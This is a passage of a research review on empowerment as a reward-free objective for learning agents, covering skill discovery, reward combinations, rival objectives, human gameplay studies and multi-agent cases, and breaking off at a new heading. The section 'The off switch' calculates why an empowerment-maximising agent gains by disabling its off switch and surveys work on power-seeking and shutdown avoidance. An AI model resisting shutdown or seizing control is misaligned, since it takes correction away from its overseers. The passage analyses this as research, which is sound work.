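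Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". All-knowing, all-powerful beings find no structure in the world to guide them, so they have to act through characters with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did in the Trojan War. An agent that seeks empowerment needs similar limits. In 2013, Salge and colleagues described the right amount of power and resolution as an open research question. The question matters in practice for any agent with a memory, because a designer who counts the memory's contents as part of the outcome may remove the differences in empowerment that would have guided the agent.

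### A switch with too many settings

A single object can offer so much control that an agent never leaves it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that becomes obsessed with a switch because it has many settings and responds immediately and predictably. A dial with 1,024 positions would give an agent 10 bits, compared with 5.93 for five steps on the open grid. A notebook would be even more attractive, because an agent that can write any ten letters in it has 47 bits of control over the page, so it might fill notebooks with random text. The paper compares this to people's fascination with computer games. An object it controls perfectly can trap this kind of agent, whereas a noisy screen can trap an agent that seeks novelty.

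The paper argues that the agent probably can't solve this problem by itself, and suggests limiting its energy. Every action would use energy, and when the supply ran low, the agent's movements would become unreliable or some actions would stop working. Its empowerment would then fall, giving it a reason to leave the switch and recharge. The paper predicts a cycle of foraging, playing and returning to base, like an animal's, and proposes an experiment to test whether limited resources have this effect.

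Limited energy would interrupt the agent's obsession with the switch but wouldn't necessarily end it. After recharging, the agent could go straight back, because the switch would still offer more control than anything else nearby. The agent would also have to foresee the shortage, which would require a long enough horizon or learning to maximise its empowerment over a long period. A real robot's energy limit is at least part of its body, whereas in a simulation it is another choice the designer makes.

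### Why health and hunger did not count in the game

The survival game had a similar problem, so Ji and colleagues counted control over the inventory but not over health, hunger or thirst.

Suppose that health has ten levels. An agent that could reach any of them on demand, even the lowest, would have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of control over its health. If it always kept its health at the maximum, an observer could not use its health level to infer which skill it was using, so its effective empowerment over its health would be zero. Constant good health therefore adds nothing to effective empowerment, whereas homeostasis consists of keeping health steady.

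Even with health left out, the agent still has a reason to avoid injury, because a dead agent can't control its inventory by collecting wood or making tools. This is the original survival argument, and it makes choosing the inventory more defensible than rewarding specific items. That choice also doesn't specify which materials to collect or what to make from them.

However, the inventory is a very informative choice in this game. Many of the achievements, such as collecting stone or making a pickaxe, directly change what the agent is carrying. A designer who knew nothing about the game would have had no obvious reason to pick the inventory from everything the agent observes. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment is sensitive to how the agent represents the world, and leave the relationship between the two as an open question.

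### Guiding skills with labels and games

In 2026, several groups let people say more directly which skills were worth learning. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person watches short clips of the agent and names the behaviour, for instance "running" or "kicking the ball", or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these names, and the agent gets extra reward for behaviour the network classifies as relevant. The method also assigns an equal share of the skills to each named behaviour, so the agent can't learn only the easiest one.

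Earlier methods asked people which of two clips they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues prove that such a comparison becomes less likely to provide any information about a relevant behaviour as the number of behaviours grows, while naming a clip doesn't have this problem. When agents reused their skills for new locomotion tasks, the naming method consistently outperformed earlier ones, including one guided by preferences. But the experiments used a program to supply the feedback, and people may disagree about what to call a clumsy run.

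Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, ask only whether a clip is good, neutral or bad, and spread each answer to similar states. They use a map like METRA's, which places states close together if the agent can get from one to the other in a few steps. This matters because a robot that has fallen over may be in nearly the same place as one that is standing, although a person would judge the two states very differently. For each state, the program measures the distance on the map to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, d₀, d₁ and d₂, and calculates a weight:

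w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

The weight multiplies METRA's usual reward for moving in the direction of the skill's label. If the distances are 3, 2 and 0.5, the state is close to a good example and its weight is 1.70. If they are 0.5, 2 and 3, the state is close to a bad one and its weight is 0.30, so the same movement receives less than a fifth of the reward. Luan and colleagues report that their agents learned varied skills, avoided hazards and did better on later tasks with little feedback. Since these skills maximise distance on a map rather than mutual information, the result is stronger evidence for human guidance than for empowerment.

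Games can guide skill learning without anyone judging individual clips. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to compete against earlier versions of themselves at sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. One policy chooses among five or six skills every ten steps and receives only the game's reward. A second policy carries out the chosen skill and receives the game's reward plus a small bonus when a classifier can identify the skill. After training, a person can replace the first policy and select skills with buttons.

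Rho and colleagues measured variety by having an AI model describe a video of each skill and then comparing the meanings of the descriptions. Skills without a recognisable purpose added nothing to the score. Their method scored about twice as high as the best unguided method for the ant and a humanoid robot, and 28% higher for a robot arm. Five people, including two of the paper's authors, then used the skills to steer the ant and the humanoid through mazes and to push a cube with the ant. They succeeded at least 84% of the time on average in each task, without further training the robots.

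Rho and colleagues conclude that mutual information mainly assigns behaviours to labels. It determines which button produces a punch and which produces a step, while the boxing game makes punching worth learning. Their view explains why skill learners without guidance can meet their objective with slightly different poses. But the guidance is itself an extrinsic reward, and designing it can take considerable work. The boxing reward includes terms for damage, facing the opponent, approaching, winning and staying in the arena, as well as penalties for jerky movements and for joints near their limits. The guidance also limits what the robot can learn, since winning a boxing match doesn't require skills such as delicate finger movements.

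### Learning which distinctions are useful

An agent might also learn for itself which distinctions are worth making. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply empowerment to an agent's model of the world. The agent's "actions" are now changes to the model, such as adding, removing or refining an element, and the outcome is the model it ends up with. If m is the current model, together with a library of reusable parts, then

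representational empowerment of m = max over p(u) of I(U; M′ | m),

where U is a sequence of changes and M′ is the later model and library. The value is high if the agent can reliably develop its model in many different ways.

Two models may differ in their details and still lead to the same behaviour. Dai and colleagues therefore compared models in their experiments by the goals an agent could achieve when it planned with them, so a distinction that didn't affect any goal didn't count in a model's favour.

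They tested the idea on 70 people in a game about flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affected one another. At each step, the players chose which property to change and whether to observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but contained more noise. The players chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine detail 38% and coarse detail 19%, and their use of medium detail increased over the four tasks. Players who used medium detail more tended to achieve more goals, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

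Representational empowerment predicted the level of detail players chose better than ordinary empowerment or the amount of information they stood to gain. Ordinary empowerment better predicted which property they would change. People may therefore use different criteria for describing a situation and for acting in it. In simulations, agents that used representational empowerment to choose their level of detail transferred more of what they learned to new tasks. In a planning problem where a language model proposed the elements, the method built smaller libraries that generalised better, and removing representational empowerment eliminated these benefits.

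With this method, the designer might not have to choose the level of detail by hand. But the calculation used in the experiments needs a set of goals, and which distinctions are useful would depend on those goals. The method also determines what an agent should represent, which is separate from what it should try to control. For example, it might determine how precisely the ant should track a ball, once there was a reason to do something with the ball.

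### Adding empowerment to a reward

A designer who has to supply some preferences anyway can state them as an ordinary reward and add empowerment to it. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody yet knew how best to combine empowerment with explicit goals. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, proposed a way to do it. In reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. They added a third term:

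V(s) = max over π of the average of [α r(s,a) + β log₂ (p(a|s,s′) / π(a|s)) + γV(s′)].

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The term p(a|s,s′) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it moved from s to s′. The weights α and β set the importance of reward and control, respectively. With β = 0 the agent maximises reward alone, and with α = 0 it maximises the sum over time of the one-step mutual information between its actions and the resulting states.

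For example, if an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability and each leads to a different cell, the observer can always identify the action. The extra term is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to one cell and two to another, the observer can only narrow the action down to two, and the term is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

The observer's guesses depend on the agent's policy, and the best policy depends on the observer's guesses, so it isn't obvious that the equation has a solution. Leibfried and colleagues prove that every state has exactly one optimal value, and that an agent can find it by repeatedly updating its estimates. Each update alternates between the policy and the guesses, much like the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

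Adding up the control measured at each step can miss control that requires several actions together. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that works like a lamp with two buttons. The agent chooses a button twice, and the lamp comes on only if the choices differ. Together, the choices determine whether the lamp is on, which is 1 bit of control. But the agent sees no effect after the first choice, and if it then forgets what it chose, it can't predict the lamp's state from the second choice alone, so the sum is zero. Adding the first choice to the agent's state would solve the problem, but this is again a decision about what the agent senses.

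The designer also has to choose the weights on reward (α) and control (β). Suppose an agent in an open room has 2 bits of control at every step, and a neighbouring dead end contains a goal worth 10 points but no way out. With γ = 0.9, staying in the room for ever is worth 2β/(1 − 0.9) = 20β. If α = 1, going straight to the goal is better only when β is below 0.5. Above that, the agent would do better to ignore the goal, even though the designer rewarded it.

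Leibfried and colleagues expected empowerment to help most early in training, when an agent's policy is still poor. Their tests on simulated robots were consistent with this. Agents that combined reward and empowerment initially did better than strong existing model-free methods, and their final results were competitive.

The earlier experiments with the waste bin and the two tunnels also combined empowerment with a task reward. In the waste bin experiment, the reward determined where the can had to end up, and empowerment made learning faster. In the tunnel experiment, the reward determined where the agent had to end up, and empowerment favoured the wider route.

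### How much of the reward is left

Empowerment comes closest to replacing reward completely when it keeps an agent alive. The bicycle controller stayed upright without any score for doing so, and the same calculation would work wherever the rider wanted to go. But someone still had to choose a horizon long enough to reveal a fall, which requires some knowledge of the danger. The 2008 cart-pole controller depended more on its designer's choices, because it sensed only the angle of the pole. If it had sensed only the position of the cart, its empowerment would have depended much less on keeping the pole up. Empowerment therefore removes the task score, but it replaces reward only partially if the designer has to choose sensors that measure what must stay upright.

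Empowerment fully replaces reward for detecting control. A disconnected lever gives an agent zero bits of control over its food, whether or not the agent is hungry, and the calculation uses no reward. But before the agent can decide what to do with the result, someone still has to specify which object matters.

How far skill learning replaces reward depends on the method. Unguided skill learning replaces it only partly. The robot practises without a task score, but its designers decide whether its skills should differ in position, speed or pose, and that choice can determine whether it walks or stands still. With the boxing robots, reward was replaced in name only, because they learned to punch from a reward for damaging their opponents.

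## Do other reward-free objectives work better?

Researchers have proposed several other objectives that could replace a task score, such as learning as much as possible, visiting as many states as possible, staying in conditions that suit the agent, or keeping its behaviour varied. Supporters of these objectives mainly object that an agent maximising empowerment finds a state that gives it a lot of control and stays there.

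### The main rivals

Curiosity usually means seeking either novelty or information gain. Novelty depends on how often the agent has been in a state:

novelty of s = −log₂ (share of past visits that were to s).

A state that accounts for one visit in eight is worth 3 bits, and one that accounts for one in 64 is worth 6. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. Both objectives lead an agent away from places it knows well. In theory, information gain should also lead the agent away from the noisy screen, because the static eventually stops changing the agent's estimates.

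State entropy is the entropy of the share of time an agent spends in each state, so an agent that maximises it divides its time as evenly as it can. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* splits this quantity into two parts:

H(S′) = H(S′|S) + I(S′;S).

Suppose a guard walks through 64 rooms in a fixed order. The guard's state entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the highest possible for 64 rooms. But each room determines the next, so the guard never makes a choice, and the mutual information between the guard's actions and the next room is zero. Another guard, who stays within three rooms and picks the next one freely each time, has only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of state entropy, but all of it comes from the guard's choices.

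Surprise minimisation works almost the other way round. The surprise of a state is −log₂ of its probability, judged by where an agent of that kind should normally be. A fish on dry land is in a very surprising state, so it acts to get back into the water. Neuroscientists call this idea the free energy principle, and active inference turns it into a rule for choosing actions. The agent prefers actions with a low expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms:

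- risk, the divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers;
- ambiguity, the uncertainty of the observations it would make there.

Someone has to specify the agent's preferred states, and those preferences determine how much control the agent ends up with. In the T-shaped maze from *Active Inference*, an agent that prefers cheese visits the cue first and so gains empowerment. An agent that prefers to see the same thing twice in a row goes straight into an arm and loses all its empowerment.

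Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the maximum occupancy principle. The agent maximises the discounted sum, over all future steps, of

α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a).

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. The weights α and β set how much each counts. A dead agent can only do nothing, so it scores zero forever, and food is valuable because it lets the agent keep moving. Kiefer describes this as inverting the traditional view that curiosity evolved to help animals obtain rewards, since rewards here are a means to continue exploring.

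### Finding a good spot and staying there

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared empowerment with maximum occupancy in a grid with four rooms and a food source in a corner of each. The agent loses one unit of energy per step and dies when it runs out. The maximum occupancy agent wandered through all four rooms but headed straight for food when its energy was low. The empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. Random moves alone don't explain the difference, because an agent that was rewarded for staying alive and eating, and made 45% of its moves at random, survived as well as the maximum occupancy agent but spent most of its time around one food source.

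Another comparison of the objectives used a cart-pole, where the agent died if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The maximum occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side. The empowerment agent held the pole near the vertical, which makes it the better choice for keeping a pole balanced. The small variation in its behavior came from sampling errors in the calculation.

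Varied behaviour can be useful in itself. In a third world, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. A mouse that maximised occupancy lured the cat around an obstacle, clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. This cat couldn't learn, but one that could would soon have known where to wait for the second mouse. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not test empowerment in this world.

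### What the settling agent was maximising

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the empowerment agents moved at each step to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment, as the 2008 cart-pole controller did. They looked five steps ahead in the grid and 0.6 seconds ahead on the cart-pole, which covered three actions of ten time steps each.

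These agents sought potential empowerment, so they got the full score for being in the middle of a room whether or not they used their options there. The maximum occupancy agent is scored on its behaviour, and it scores nothing for a step if its action was certain in advance. The experiments therefore compare scoring states with scoring behaviour, as well as control with variety.

An objective based on control can also score behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β approximates empowerment added up over time, because it rewards varied actions with predictable results. They did not test this version, but they point out that β makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the second entropy is always zero. Their four-room grid was deterministic, so an agent using the approximation would have behaved like the maximum occupancy agent and visited all four rooms. The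 objection is therefore strong against seeking potential empowerment but doesn't apply to every way of maximising control.

The two objectives do differ when there is noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy, so that the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. With a positive β, the maximum occupancy agent could be drawn to this room, and more strongly as β increased. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food. One-step empowerment is zero in such a room, so an agent seeking it would have no reason to go in.

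Maximum occupancy and empowerment also differ in how they treat actions that have no effect. Suppose a panel has eight buttons that do nothing. With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that presses them at random earns 3 bits per press under maximum occupancy, but the panel adds nothing to its empowerment. Maximum occupancy therefore depends on which actions the designer makes available in each state. The designer has to state that a dead agent has only one action, because with nine actions that did nothing it would earn log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per step, while its empowerment would still be zero. The 2022 version of the paper also reports that giving the agent the same nine actions in every living state, even next to walls, changed its behaviour.

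### Two food sources that may be empty

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the three objectives in a 5-by-5 grid where food appears and disappears at random in two opposite corners. The agent can tell whether a corner has food only when it is standing there. It uses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 from a meal and can store up to 30.

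The active inference agent preferred all living states equally and gave death a low preference. A setting called the inverse temperature determined how consistently it chose the action with the lowest expected free energy. Raising this setting from 0.5 to 10 increased its average lifespan from 539 steps to 4,883, but reduced its state entropy from 3.9 bits to 1.0 (equal time in each of the 25 cells would have given 4.64 bits). At the highest setting, it spent 99.8% of its time at one food source.

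The maximum occupancy agent lived about as long as the active inference agent did at a setting of 0.8, but it explored more.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

For this lifespan, maximum occupancy gives more exploration, but active inference at a high setting is much better if only survival matters. Active inference's results also depend on the penalty for dying. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, although the low preference for death they gave the agent implied a penalty of about 1,382. With the higher penalty, the agent lived longer and explored less. With no penalty, all but the more consistent versions of the agent rated near-starvation above full energy.

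The empowerment agent went to one food source and explored only the area around it, much like the active inference agent. But it looked only five steps ahead, while the others looked about 100. The food sources were eight steps apart, so an agent at one source couldn't include the other in its calculation. The calculation was also open-loop, so it ignored the possibility of checking a corner and going elsewhere if there was no food.

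The short horizon is partly unfair to empowerment, but it also reflects how much computation the objective takes. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose it because a ten-step horizon would have taken far more. The other two objectives are sums over time steps, so they can use the Bellman equation, and looking further ahead takes much less computation. Learned estimates such as those of the SEE agent might give empowerment a longer horizon, but neither comparison used such estimates.

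### Empowerment as a bonus for exploration

Empowerment works better when it isn't the agent's only objective. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, added it to a task reward that the agent received only when it finished the task. They trained one network to predict the next sensor reading from the current one, and another to predict it from both the current reading and the agent's action. The more the action improved the prediction, the larger the agent's bonus. For comparison, a curiosity-driven agent received a bonus for sensor readings that a network reconstructed poorly, which were usually new ones.

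The table shows the average number of training steps before each agent succeeded consistently, over ten runs per task. A run that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps.

| Task | No bonus | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Find a key behind one door and use it to open another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

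Curiosity was clearly the best bonus in the first task, although the empowerment bonus also reduced training to a tenth. In the second task, the differences weren't statistically significant, because each average depended heavily on a single bad run. Without that run, curiosity was significantly faster than the other two. The empowerment agent was fastest in the third task. It was clearly faster than the curious agent, but its advantage over the agent without a bonus was barely significant in a one-sided test, whose direction Massari and colleagues had chosen after seeing the results.

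The bonus is also only loosely related to empowerment. It covers only one step ahead and measures the influence of the actions the agent takes, rather than the maximum influence the agent could have. Massari and colleagues needed several assumptions to connect the two, and they call their results preliminary. The experiment does show that a reward for control can help an agent find things, even though empowerment contains no term for learning.

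### Curiosity with a sense of danger

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared the objectives without any task reward. They used a grid with walls, deadly lava, and ice on which the agent slipped at random. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. It learned what its actions did by counting their results.

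The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it and slipped into the lava. The empowerment agent never died, but it stayed where it had started. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had found that it couldn't control its movements there. It made more discoveries per death than the agent that sought only information gain.

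The empowerment agent failed for two reasons. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and its state consisted of its position and direction. On ordinary floor, these actions always led to three different states, even next to a wall. One-step empowerment was therefore log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits everywhere on the floor, so the agent could gain nothing by moving. Its model also initially assumed that every result was equally likely after any action, which gave untried states an empowerment of zero, and the agent had no reason to test this underestimate. A longer horizon would fix only the first problem.

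Mantiuk and colleagues then used an agent that learned its own description of the world from images. They trained it with only intrinsic rewards in four kinds of grid, each either predictable or partly random and either harmless or dangerous, and then tested it on new grids with a task reward.

Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable grids, and empowerment worked best in random ones. In the predictable grids, the empowerment agent settled far from walls and lava. In the random grids, staying put didn't preserve its control, so it kept moving. The information-gain agent often kept watching walls that moved at random, though in theory information gain should prevent this. Combining information gain with empowerment was generally at least as good as using either one alone, but the benefit was smaller than in the first experiment.

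These results favour combining curiosity, which makes an agent look for new things, with empowerment, which keeps it away from places where it would lose control. They don't show how much weight each should have. Mantiuk and colleagues tried only adding and multiplying the two, and suggest that an agent could learn to adjust the weights to its environment.

### Players who combine elements

People explore new worlds well without a score, so researchers have examined which objective best describes what people do. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed how 29,493 players played the online game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible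 combinations produce anything. Players tried 158 combinations on average and found 51 elements, without any external reward.

Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements a player could make by combining it with others. For example, "human" can make 83 elements and "alien" can make one. This differs from channel capacity because it also counts combinations with elements the player doesn't have yet. Since players don't know the rules in advance, the researchers trained neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names to estimate what each combination would produce. They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead.

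Empowerment predicted players' choices better (regression coefficient 0.38) than a preference for elements they had rarely used (0.22). Players also tended to continue after making elements with many uses, but recent successes in themselves made them more likely to stop.

Players may instead just want their combinations to work, which would look like a preference for empowerment because a combination that produces nothing has none. To test this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failed ones only with other failures. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's actual rules, still predicted the choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. The desire to make something new may therefore account for much of the original effect.

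They also ran an experiment that removed players' knowledge of the elements. One group of 97 people played a smaller version of the game with familiar names and pictures, and another 98 played the same version with scrambled pictures and invented names. Empowerment predicted choices in the first group (0.30) but not in the second (−0.05). We would expect this if people seek elements they believe will be useful, because nobody can guess what a "vode" is for. But players also couldn't guess which combinations would succeed, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

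The game can't test the objection about settling down, because players keep every element they make, however often they use it. They never have to choose between keeping their options and trying something new.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, the survival game with 22 achievements. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without a score or instructions about what to achieve. The agents trained for a million steps to seek state entropy, novelty or the game's own reward. Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic objectives on every measure, including the number of achievements and how much of the map they visited.

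Among both adults and children, those who unlocked more achievements had higher state entropy and empowerment. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements. State entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should seek variety early and control later. That would fit the results of Mantiuk and colleagues, whose empowerment agent needed curiosity to get started.

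The correlation doesn't show that players were seeking control, partly because of how Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment. They computed one-step empowerment from the actions each player had tried. A player who has tried only one action in a situation has zero empowerment there. If the player tries another action and gets a different result, empowerment can rise to 1 bit, even though that action was available all along. This measure will therefore tend to rise as people experiment, whatever their reasons.

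State entropy and empowerment are related to the achievements by design. Lidayan and colleagues described each state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. Making a pickaxe is an achievement, and it also creates new states in which the player can do new things. A player who only wanted to find a diamond would need several tools first, so they would end up with high state entropy and high empowerment without seeking either.

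Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves, and some of the children mentioned goals of this kind, such as "I need to mine some stuff". Among the ten children who spoke often enough to include, those who mentioned goals more often tended to explore better. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and talking about goals may simply be a sign of interest in the game.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by letting players choose between a tool that opens up many possibilities and one that brings them closer to a goal they have chosen. Testing the suggestion about timing would require a different experiment, in which some agents seek state entropy first and empowerment later, and others do the reverse. Lidayan and colleagues' results can't replace that experiment, because none of their agents was trained to seek empowerment.

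## What happens when others share the world?

Most of the agents in these comparisons were alone in their environments. When several agents share a world, each one's actions change what the others can do, but an agent that maximises its own empowerment ignores how much control the others have.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a switch for the same lamp, as on a staircase, and every press reverses the lamp. If Ben never touches his switch, Ann has 1 bit of control over the lamp. If he presses it half the time without her knowing when, she has none. Ann can therefore raise her empowerment by taping over Ben's switch. Ben would lose all his control over the lamp, but his loss doesn't affect her empowerment. She also gains nothing from the loss itself. If Ben told her each time he pressed his switch, she could respond and regain her full bit without the tape.

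### The off switch

An agent that is switched off has zero empowerment, like a dead one. Suppose a robot has 3 bits of empowerment at every step, discounts later steps with γ = 0.9, and faces a 10% chance per step that someone will switch it off for good. Its discounted total is 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 15.8 bits. If it disabled the switch, the total would be 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 bits. Even if disabling the switch permanently reduced its empowerment by a third, to 2 bits per step, the total would still be higher, at 20 bits.

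This incentive follows from the definition, but to act on it the robot has to foresee that someone may switch it off, which takes a long enough horizon and a model of people, and it has to be able to stop them. The incentive applies to agents that seek states of high potential empowerment, whereas a skill learner could learn to switch itself off as just another skill, like jumping into a pit.

Agents that maximise reward have a similar incentive. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, in worlds with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions keep the agent's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. These agents stay on as a means to collecting reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an agent that maximises empowerment seeks power directly, even when power brings no extra reward. This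 follows from the definition of empowerment. The paper also argues, less convincingly, that an ideal reward-maximising agent ends up maximising empowerment. Its proof shows that a gap between two policies closes as the agent learns, which makes an estimate of empowerment accurate but doesn't necessarily make empowerment high. The paper contains no experiments.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposes a way to keep a reward-maximising robot from disabling its off switch. If the robot is uncertain what its reward should be, and treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about that, it has a reason to leave the switch alone. This approach doesn't carry over easily to an agent that maximises its own empowerment. Such an agent may be unsure how much control it has, but a person's wish to switch it off doesn't suggest that control is the wrong objective.

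Resisting shutdown also falls far short of taking control away from people in general. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the mathematical work on reward maximisers gives no extended argument for this step. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the same line of research as that mathematical work, concedes that nobody yet formally understands if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The survival experiments don't settle the question either, because their agents escaped lava and predators but no person was trying to switch them off.

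### Conflict and shared gain

Philippe Capdepuy and his colleagues studied what happens when several agents each maximise their own empowerment. According to Salge and colleagues' summary of the results, in some worlds one agent can gain control only at another's expense, while in others selfish agents all end up with high empowerment or settle into an equilibrium like those of game theory.

In one of Capdepuy's simulations, from 2007, agents on a grid could sense only how many other agents lay in each direction. An isolated agent had no empowerment because its movements changed nothing it could sense, while an agent in a dense crowd couldn't move. Agents that evolved to maximise their own empowerment arranged themselves into structures that gave them both something to sense and room to move.

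Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended the calculation for small pushes to several agents. They treat each agent as a sender transmitting to itself, and the other agents' actions as interference on the line. With a single channel, an agent's empowerment is

E = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference)),

where the signal is the power of the agent's own pushes as they reach its sensor, and the interference is the power of everyone else's. With a signal of 15 and noise of 1, the agent has 2 bits. If another agent adds interference of 4, it has 1 bit. Each agent divides its power by water-filling, taking the others' choices as given, and the program repeats this until no agent can gain by changing its own division. The agents then act to increase either their own empowerment (the selfish version) or that of a chosen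 partner (the altruistic version).

The first test used two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent had a motor at its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When both were selfish and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. Two selfish agents of similar strength could both get upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If one agent was altruistic, its partner got upright in many more cases, including some where the partner's motor was too weak to lift it unaided.

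The second test was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, they soon all moved the same way, and each lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another run, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another while the leader moved in the opposite direction, which gave the leader more control over its heading and left them with less over theirs.

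The pendulum experiment shows that domination can arise without any agent seeking it, since the stronger agent's objective contained nothing about holding its partner down. How far this generalises is unclear, because Shah and colleagues gave the agents exact models of simple physics and no tasks. Agents' behaviour also depends heavily on what they sense. In an earlier study by other researchers, agents that tried to keep many different views open formed a cohesive flock with a shared direction, instead of two opposing streams.

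### Empowering someone else

If a selfish agent can take control from others, a designer might have it maximise someone else's empowerment. Salge and Polani proposed this in 2017 in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. But to follow the laws, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani suggested using empowerment to express protection, responsiveness and self-preservation without language. They were sceptical of simple kill switches, since stopping a robot during a vital job could hurt someone. They didn't regard their proposal as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

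The year before, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had applied the idea to computer-controlled companions in a dungeon game. The companion chose the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × its own empowerment.

Transfer empowerment is the companion's influence on what the player senses, and it gives the companion a reason to stay near enough to help. The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, followed the player down a narrow corridor and tried not to stand in the way. When enemies threatened both, it saved itself first if the player would only be hurt, but sacrificed itself if the player was about to die.

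The researchers had to make two corrections by hand. Injuries in the game didn't affect what a character could do until its health reached zero, so a companion that looked two turns ahead ignored the player's wounds until death was close. The researchers made the companion assume that a character's actions failed more often as its health fell. The companion also avoided the player, because it considered every possible player action, including shooting the companion. The researchers added a "trust" rule that removed player actions that would probably kill the companion from its calculations. The companion then stayed within range because it assumed the player wouldn't kill it, not because it was willing to let the player do so.

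Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment and judged the behaviour by watching a few scenarios. They didn't test whether people enjoyed playing with the companion or did better with its help.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a more recent method, which trains a writing and coding assistant on text people have already written. A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the assistant learns to supply the longest one whose total probability stays above a threshold. If every word has a probability of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant writes 13 words, because 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. Writing predictable text gives a person little control over the result, so the assistant writes the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the person, without having to infer what they are trying to build.

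### Helping one person at another's expense

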